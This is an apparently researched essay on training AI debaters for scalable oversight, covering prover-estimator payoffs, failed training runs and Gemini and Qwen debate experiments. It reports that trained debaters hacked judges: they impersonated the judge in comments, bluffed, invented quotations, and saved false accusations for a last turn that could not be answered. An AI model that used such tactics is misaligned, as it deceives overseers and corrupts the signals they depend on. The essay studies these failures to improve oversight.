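Each argument has a sensitivity, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. An argument that needs all of its ten subclaims has ρ = 10. One that needs two out of three, when all three are true, has ρ = 1.5. The protocol fixes a value of ρ in advance and sets r = 1/ρ. There are d rounds, numbered downwards from d to 1, and then a final human judgement. A July 2026 revision of the paper, which corrected an error in the original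 definition of stability, gives Alice these payoffs:

- At the start, Bob states the probability that the answer is yes, and the protocol draws a yes or a no with that probability. Alice gets r^(d+1) if the draw matches her own answer, and nothing otherwise.
- In round k, she gets r^k × a × (m − p). Here p is the probability Bob already gave to the current claim, and a is Alice's verdict on it: +1 for too low, −1 for too high and 0 for about right. The protocol draws truth values for the new subclaims from Bob's new probabilities, and m is 1 if they support the claim and 0 if they don't.
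- At the bottom, she gets a × (h − p), where h is 1 if the human judge accepts the last claim and 0 if not.

Bob gets the negative of each payoff. The starting payoff rewards Alice for giving an answer Bob finds likely. The round payoffs reward her for noticing that Bob's probabilities for the parts don't fit his probability for the whole. The final payoff rewards her for leading the debate to a claim on which Bob and the human judge disagree.

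Suppose Alice says that a drug works because at least two of three trials succeeded, and in fact all three did. The debate has one round, and ρ is 2, so r is ½. The table shows her average payoffs if she plays well.

| Bob's probabilities | Start | Round 1 | Human check | Alice's total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 for the drug, 1 for each trial | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 for the drug, 1 for each trial | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
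| 0.2 for the drug, 0.47 for each trial | 0.05 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

Doubting the drug reduces Bob's loss by 0.20 at the start, but he later loses more than that, so his total loss is smallest when he is honest. In the second row, he admits that the trials succeeded and is penalized for contradicting his first estimate. In the third, he stays consistent by saying there's an 80% chance that two of the trials failed, and loses more when the human judge checks one.

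Suppose Alice is lying with an argument of ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and nobody knows which. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that each claim has a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and one time in ten she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing, and Bob has defended himself without finding the error.

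The round payoffs are rewards for individual turns, but they aren't changes in a potential function, so the shaping theorem doesn't cover them. They define a new game, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to prove separately that honest answers win it.

### Small payoffs first, large ones last

Alice gets no reward at the moment she chooses a subclaim. She gets one in the next round if Bob contradicts himself there. If he stays consistent, any reward comes only when the human judge rules, perhaps several levels down.

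The payoffs also grow as the debate goes on. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the starting payoff is at most 1/256, the payoffs for the three rounds are at most 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the payoff for the human check is at most 1. The payoffs need to grow so that an honest Alice who finally catches Bob gains more than she lost in all the earlier rounds. But this gives the least weight to the opening answer, which the trainer cares about most.

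Here, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of 1/256, while a good Bob can keep the average close to zero for an Alice who always lies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, or 64 in this case. If Bob had to pick at random among ten subclaims in each round, it would take 1,000. Their estimate looks optimistic when the last claim is uncertain. If Bob is 90% sure of that claim and Alice bets against him, her last payoff typically varies by 0.3, and averaging that variation down to 1/256 takes about 5,900 debates. If he is 99.9% sure, it takes only about 65.

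The proof shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training would find his strategy. It constructs the strategy by gradient descent, using the true answer to every subclaim at each step, so nobody could run the procedure on a question that needs debate. The strategy's size also grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

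Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, because in the theorem Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds his best reply to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

### Sound arguments that these rules reject

The protocol protects Bob from obfuscation by not accepting delicate arguments, even correct ones. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter account of the original version, Barnes wrote that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples and that it rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Under the revised definition, such a proof has a ρ equal to its number of steps. The protocol can accept the proof if the trainer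 sets ρ that high, but it then loses its advantage over guessing.

Jacob Pfau replied that obfuscation might now reduce only usefulness, not safety, which would be real progress. Barnes answered that this had always been the problem. Anyone can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is telling obfuscated arguments from long honest ones. Irving agreed that researchers need experiments to measure how often the problem occurs. It may be rare if most true conclusions have several independent lines of support.

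*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilities with a simpler choice for Bob. He can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive, which wins the debate, or choose a subclaim to dispute. Suppose Alice says that most of 99 papers support her claim, and names 66 that do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 really support her, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. If Bob disputes one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of catching her. If she names only 50, a single paper that doesn't support her is enough to overturn the majority, and a random pick might find it only one time in 50. Bob can then win by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

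This version guarantees more. Honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to keep adapting to Alice, and the result holds for every question instead of on average. But the guaranteed chance of catching a lie in one debate is only ρ^(−d), which shrinks with every level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a lying Alice could win 63 debates out of 64 against a Bob who plays perfectly. The remedy is to repeat the debate many times. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers. So changing the rules can't make the reward frequent when an argument is both deep and sensitive.

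### A training run that went nowhere

These results all concern debaters who already play well. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) predicts that the number of queries needed to judge a debate grows only logarithmically, but it lists as an open question whether debates between real language models behave that way.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each one a probability, and the prover chose which subclaim to debate next. At the end of the debate, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the human judge and decided by majority vote over several checks.

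Both debaters started from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model but had separate weights. The estimator trained on its Brier score. Its reward for each subclaim was −(y − p)², where p was its probability that the subclaim was true and y was 1 if the judge models labelled the subclaim true and 0 if they labelled it false. A probability of 0.8 therefore earned −0.04 on a subclaim labelled true and −0.64 on one labelled false. The prover's reward covered the whole debate and favoured subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and arguments that led to the right answer. The prover trained with GRPO, DeepSeek's group-average method, and a penalty for moving away from the original model.

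Neither debater clearly learned anything. The estimator's Brier score stayed within a somewhat narrower range than in a run without training, but the score didn't steadily improve, and the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence, a measure of how far it had moved from the original model, stayed almost flat. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, with prover rewards near zero and Brier scores that still fluctuated. The largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

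Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimisation, where a game rewards honesty at equilibrium but gradient-based training has no path to that equilibrium. They call the failure structural and not a matter of scale. But the limitations they list could explain the failure more simply. The models were small, the debates were shallow, the judge models gave noisy labels, and nothing in the training directly rewarded coherent subclaims. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next had little to do with the first. The estimator's output was close to 0.5 every time, although its input included the passage.

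The training schedule may also matter. The prover was updated only every fifth iteration, so it got 20 updates in a run of 100 iterations. Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents settling into degenerate strategies, but a flat KL divergence suggests that the prover's strategy had hardly changed. If so, the experiment can't show which strategy the incentives would have produced.

The estimator's failure is more informative about credit assignment. It had a separate label for every subclaim and didn't have to wait for a verdict, so it should have been able to tell which of its estimates were wrong. It still estimated poorly despite these dense rewards, so the cause was more likely the labels, the subclaims or its ability to read a long passage than credit assignment. The prover may have had a credit assignment problem, but fixing it would have helped little while the prover's subclaims made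 no sense.

Guan and Hou suggest tackling these problems in order, first making the judge's labels reliable, then collecting coherent subclaims and training the estimator on them alone, and only then training the prover against a frozen estimator. If the prover gets enough updates to change its behaviour and still fails to improve against a well-calibrated opponent, their explanation will be much harder to dismiss.

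## Is credit assignment what stops debaters from learning to refute?

The prover that Guan and Hou trained hardly changed, so their run can't show what debaters learn when training has a large effect. Training changed the debaters much more in two other 2026 projects. In both, Alice got better at solving problems while Bob learned to bluff, though some of his criticism was real. Better credit assignment would help Bob if he bluffed because training credited the wrong words for his wins, but not if he bluffed because bluffing persuaded the judge.

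### What the Gemini debaters learned

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic makes a weak judge harder to fool. In their baseline, A, the judge voted on Alice's solution without hearing from a critic. AB added one critique from Bob, and ABA also gave Alice a rebuttal. The problems were competition mathematics with known answers, but the researchers used those answers in the rewards only in one comparison run, which rewarded Alice for a correct final answer.

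They were looking for judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors and not by being right. To detect it, they compared the verdicts with the true answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and it rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if three in four of Alice's solutions were correct, a judge that accepted everything would be 75% accurate.

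Without Bob, Alice soon hacked the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, and the MCC fell steadily. She padded her solutions with comments impersonating the judge, or a Bob who could find nothing wrong. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

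With one critique from Bob, the MCC held up for much longer. Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with Bob, and 77.3% when the true answers supplied the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that the peak with debate was really higher than the peak without a critic, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. After the peak, Alice's accuracy stayed near its best level with Bob and declined without him. This matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy, because on problems with no known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training.

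Early in training, Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did, even when his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. In preliminary runs with no limit on critique length, he wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but risked cutting short a refutation that needed more explanation. In a blog post about the work, Kenton and colleagues say that Bob still used bold type and capitals, and insisted that Alice's solution contained a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

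Some of Bob's refutations were real, though. In one published debate, Alice had to find the smallest possible value of a product. She reduced the problem to a cubic equation that needed three positive roots, but checked only that its derivative had real roots, which isn't enough. Bob correctly pointed out that the cubic has only one real root in the case she had chosen, and the judge ruled for him. Alice's answer was about 15.86, slightly below the true minimum of about 15.97, so a plausibility check would not have caught the error.

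The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, Bob mainly bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice and falsely claiming that she had misread the question. When he had a valid point, it was nearly always that she had copied something down wrongly. Giving Alice a rebuttal (ABA) kept the verdicts closer to the truth than AB did, and she became nearly as accurate as she had been in AB with the normal judge. However, her rebuttals were full of capitals and accusations against Bob. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference in preliminary runs.

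The team can tolerate a dishonest Bob because they keep only Alice's first turn after training. In one experiment with the weakened judge, they prompted both debaters to mislead. Alice learned to ignore the prompt and solve the problems, while Bob kept inventing errors throughout training. Her peak accuracy was roughly the same as in debates with ordinary prompts, although the judge's verdicts were worse. So Alice can learn a good deal from an opponent who never learns to refute her honestly.

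### Agreeing first and attacking last

Another team trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, to debate problems from the harder levels of MATH, a widely used set of competition questions. The judge was either the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B or a copy of the Qwen model. In the two-turn version, the proposer gave a solution and the critic replied once. In the four-turn version, the proposer then answered the critique and the critic replied a final time. Each role had its own baseline.

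With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate improved the proposals more than training without a critic did, but less than training on the true answers. With the Qwen judge, which could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start, the methods produced similar results. These results come from a single random seed, so the ranking might change if the experiment were repeated.

In the four-turn debates, critics learned to denounce solutions whether or not they were wrong. The Llama judge began to reject far more correct solutions after about 50 updates, and the Qwen judge did so more gradually. The critic said in its first turn that the proposal appeared correct, then declared the same proposal incorrect in its last turn, using harsh and emotive language.

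Proposals kept improving even though the judge was rejecting good ones, because each role's reward is compared with that role's own baseline, its average reward. Suppose that half the proposals are right, and that the judge accepts 10% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. The average reward is 0.06, so a right proposal has an average advantage of +0.04 and a wrong one −0.04. Training still favours right answers, but the signal is weak. If the judge accepted 90% of right proposals and 30% of wrong ones, training would need only about a twentieth as many debates to measure the difference equally well.

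The researchers blame the rules of the debate, under which the critic gains only by getting the proposal rejected and nobody can answer its last turn. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. Simultaneous statements would stop the critic from having the last word, but a flaw it invented in its final statement would still go unanswered. The penalty seems more promising, but someone has to decide whether the proposer has shown that the critique is spurious, and that would presumably be the same judge that accepted the critique in the first place.

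Misdirected credit could explain why the critic opens by agreeing. A final reward gives that agreement the same credit as the attack that follows it. If the attack wins the debate by itself, the agreement adds nothing, and it may have become common through luck in this one seed. But the agreement may have deserved its credit, because it could be a good tactic. It gives the proposer nothing to rebut in turn 3, and the critic then makes its real accusation when it is too late for the proposer to reply.

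We could test whether opening with agreement helps the critic by taking a debate in which it did so, replacing that turn with a specific objection, and letting the models play on several times. If the critic wins less often, the agreement was helping, but if it wins as often as before, the agreement was an accident. Neither result would give the critic a reason to drop the final attack, because that attack persuades the judge.

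Having the last word is probably part of the explanation. When Kenton and colleagues gave Alice a rebuttal, which took the last word away from Bob, their weakened judge did better. The rebuttal also gave the judge more information, so this isn't a clean test. Alice's shouting shows that a debater on either side may abuse the last word.

### Why exact credit would not stop the bluffing

In AB, Bob speaks only once, so the whole reward goes to the right turn, yet he still bluffed. The rebuttals in ABA also suggest that credit assignment isn't the problem. Kenton and colleagues trained every turn by comparing alternatives that followed the same history, so a loud rebuttal couldn't get credit for a good solution earlier in the debate. If Alice learned to shout, the most likely reason is that shouting won her votes.

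Suppose Alice is right in 75% of debates, and Bob finds and proves every error in the other 25%. If he concedes whenever she is right, he wins 25% of debates. If he also attacks her correct solutions, and the judge believes him one time in five, he wins 40%. A perfect credit-assignment method would assign bluffing against a correct solution a value 0.2 higher than conceding, so Bob would learn to bluff sooner.

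Bob has more reason to bluff as Alice improves. If she is right 95% of the time, he can win only 5% of debates honestly, but the same bluffs would raise his share to 24%. This may have made the Qwen critics worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training began, and suspect that this is why its trainers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. When a model makes few real errors, its critic can win most debates only by bluffing.

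The untrained critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments didn't have this incentive, because they could agree with a solution and were not competing for a fixed reward. In the three pairings where they helped, they made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution, while it rejected correct ones at roughly the same rate. The trained Qwen critics made the judge reject many more correct solutions. The models and tasks differ, but the zero-sum reward plausibly accounts for much of the contrast.

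This incentive was absent from the side experiment in which Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained only Bob, because Bob gained by supporting her when she was right. He learned to classify solutions well, but he was still slow to learn how to win the judge over to the truth. He had only one turn and was rewarded for honesty, so the remaining difficulty was persuading the judge.

A judge who is hard to sway can look very much like a credit-assignment problem. Suppose the judge reaches the right verdict 65% of the time when Bob gives it bad advice and 75% when he gives it good advice. With one vote per debate, the trainer would need nearly 170 debates of each kind before the difference was twice its typical error. In the classification task, Bob scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single pair of attempts shows the difference. The final reward therefore gives a clear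 training signal in classification but is mostly noise in debate. The researchers warn, though, that the two reward curves aren't directly comparable.

### Critics with a better judge, and critics without training

If the judge is the obstacle, a critic with a reliable judge should learn to find real errors from a final reward alone. *RLAC* (2025) comes close to testing this. One model wrote a short biography, and a critic named one claim in it that was probably false. An external validator checked the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim was false, the critic scored 1 and the writer 0; otherwise the scores were reversed. Both models trained on these scores.

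In eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%. A rival method that checked every fact reached 87% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. Training against a learned reward model, which scored each biography as a whole, reached only 72%. Critics that kept learning also worked better than fixed ones. So a critic can learn to find real mistakes from one win-or-loss signal when the signal is accurate. But this critic's task was easier than Bob's, because it only had to name a false claim and didn't have to persuade anyone.

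Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied what happens when critics use their most effective critiques without any training. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair. They then calculated how accurate Alice would be if she used the solution the judge scored highest out of several, and Bob used the critique that lowered her score most. This avoids credit assignment because the judge's score selects a finished critique, so no algorithm has to work out which part of it mattered.

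On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made Alice less accurate as her win rate rose. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Selecting Bob's most damaging critiques made almost no further difference on programming, logic puzzles or formal proofs. If poor credit assignment were Bob's main problem, selecting his winning critiques should have visibly helped Alice. The critiques that most persuaded the judge seem to have been about as informative as the average one.

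But the main results rest on only 28 problems, and the estimates become noisier as the selection becomes stricter. When the researchers added a rebuttal, better critiques seemed to help slightly on programming problems, but the effect was within the margin of error. Training may also put more pressure on a critic than choosing the best of ten does. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that training Alice against a frozen critic worked no better than training her without one. Alice could learn over thousands of updates to get round a critic that never changes, and sampling from an untrained model wouldn't reveal this.

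The judge's errors also depend on more than its general ability. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters before several AI judges. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the fall might have been chance. Two judges that were equally accurate before reading the debates could therefore train Bob quite differently.

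### Credit inside a single turn

One turn is still a long sequence of choices. Before Bob writes his critique, he reasons privately, with no limit on length, and does most of the work of finding an error there. His reward then applies to everything, including the calculation that exposed the bad cubic, the dead ends before it, and the capital letters in the critique. So even though AB rules out confusion about which of Bob's turns earned the reward, it doesn't show which choices within a turn did.

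The classification experiment suggests that debaters can learn despite this confusion. Bob's reasoning received undivided credit there as well, and he still learned to recognise wrong solutions. Undivided credit may be a bigger obstacle to learning to explain an error. Arcadia Alignment's critics had no private reasoning, so they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. The researchers note that by then the judge would be very suspicious. A single score for the turn can't reward the sentence that identified the real flaw while penalising the sentences before it.

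Kenton and colleagues tried dividing Alice's solutions into numbered steps, each with a character limit, to make them easier to check. Alice's accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then declined faster. The researchers suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics. The judge still gave one verdict on the whole solution, which every step shared, so the experiment didn't test step rewards.

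They also tried showing the judge two solutions at once and rewarding the one it preferred, much as Rosu and Wang did with their auditors. But here Alice hacked the judge faster than in the baseline, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. So we can't assume that side-by-side comparisons will repair a bad judge, though nobody has reported trying them on Bob's critiques during debate training.

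### Why so few debates are long

Most debate training has given each side one or two turns, so there has been little credit to divide. In Anthropic's early attempts at debate, models failed to engage with their opponents and lacked the coherence for several rounds. So in 2023 its researchers had each debater, a version of Claude 2, write just one statement without seeing the other's. The debaters argued for different answers to a question about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Each debater's one statement received the whole reward, which was the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers.

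Later versions of the debaters beat earlier ones. The researchers also trained the judge on the correct answers, which raised its accuracy on new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without reading the debates stayed at about 67%, so the improvement came from learning to use the arguments. This training directly reduces the judge's errors, at least where answers are available. But the debaters could only anticipate each other's arguments, so the runs can't show whether either would have learned to rebut one.

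Models can now follow an argument over many turns, but debate training has made little use of this ability. Arnesen and colleagues gave each debater two speeches and used replays to assign credit to them, but the second speeches hardly helped the judge. Brown, Kirch and colleagues varied the number of rounds and found that longer debates slightly slowed learning, even on ordinary questions. A sparse reward could explain this. Nobody appears to have published a larger debate training run since August 2026. The review of debate training in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October, ends with Kenton and colleagues' study.

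The evidence that credit assignment isn't the obstacle comes from short debates, where it had the least chance to cause trouble. Pernot and Retault's theory predicts that credit assignment does more harm as routine turns accumulate, and a critic with ten turns might have many routine ones. A bad judge could still be the larger problem in a debate that long, but the short experiments don't show that it is.

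### An experiment that could decide the matter

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says in its summary of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues that a developer has to show two separate things: that training finds good play, and that good play is honest. If the reward is bad, more exploration needn't lead to better results, and the same is true of more accurate credit. UK AISI also suggests training Bob further while Alice stays fixed, to see whether he can still lower her reward.

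Kenton and colleagues played earlier and later versions of the Gemini debaters against each other, and found that Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%. A good first test would be to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further with better credit assignment. If Bob then exposed real errors in Alice's solutions, there were refutations he hadn't learned in the original training. If he won only by finding new bluffs, the judge would be the more likely reason he hadn't learned to refute.

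A full experiment would start with a set of solutions, half of them correct and half containing one planted error whose location the researchers had recorded. Kenton and colleagues did almost this when they prompted a model to solve the problem privately and then hide one subtle mistake, such as a wrong sign, in its visible solution. Someone would have to check the results, because their Alice sometimes made the mistake obvious or even wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer.

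Alice would stay frozen so that a changing opponent couldn't confuse the result. Bob would get four turns, and Alice would reply after each of the first three. Before training, the researchers would sample many debates on each flawed solution to check that Bob sometimes finds the planted error, since no method can credit a refutation he never tries.

They would then train separate copies of Bob with three kinds of reward:

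- the verdict alone, shared by all four turns;
- replays, which compare several versions of one turn after the same history;
- turn rewards, equal to the change in an interim judgement from one of Bob's turns to the next.

Each copy would get the same number of written turns and judge votes, so that replays couldn't win merely by using more computing power.

Each kind of reward would be tested with two judges. The accurate judge would know where the planted error was and rule for Bob only if he had identified it and explained it correctly. The error-prone judge would ignore 30% of true refutations and believe 20% of false accusations, or more if Bob wrote them in bold type. The bias towards bold type is included because random mistakes average out over many votes, while Bob can learn to exploit a consistent weakness. Whichever judge gave the verdict would also make the interim judgements.

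Bob's win rate wouldn't be enough to interpret the results, because he can win by bluffing as well as by refuting. To tell the possible causes apart, the researchers would have to measure how often he names the planted error in flawed solutions and how often he invents an error in correct ones.

| Result | Most likely obstacle |
|---|---|
| With the accurate judge, Bob learns to refute much faster from replays or turn rewards than from the verdict alone | Credit assignment |
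| With the accurate judge, all three rewards teach him to refute; with the error-prone judge, all three teach him to bluff | The judge's errors |
| With the error-prone judge, replays or turn rewards teach him to refute, but the verdict alone does not | Noise from the judge, which makes credit harder to assign |
| Even with the accurate judge, none of the rewards teaches him to refute | Bob's ability, or too few attempts at the right refutation |

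For debates as short as those in 2026, the second outcome seems most likely. Bob might also keep making false accusations with the accurate judge, because a failed bluff scores no worse than a concession. That would be a fault in the payoffs, which replays wouldn't fix. Repeating the experiment with ten turns for Bob would show whether the verdict alone stops being enough as debates get longer.

The cost isn't prohibitive. The estimate for the Qwen debates was about $250 for a four-turn run of 100 updates, each based on 512 debates. Three rewards, two judges and five random seeds make 30 runs, or roughly $7,500 at that price. Bob's extra turns and a stronger model as the accurate judge would both add to the cost.
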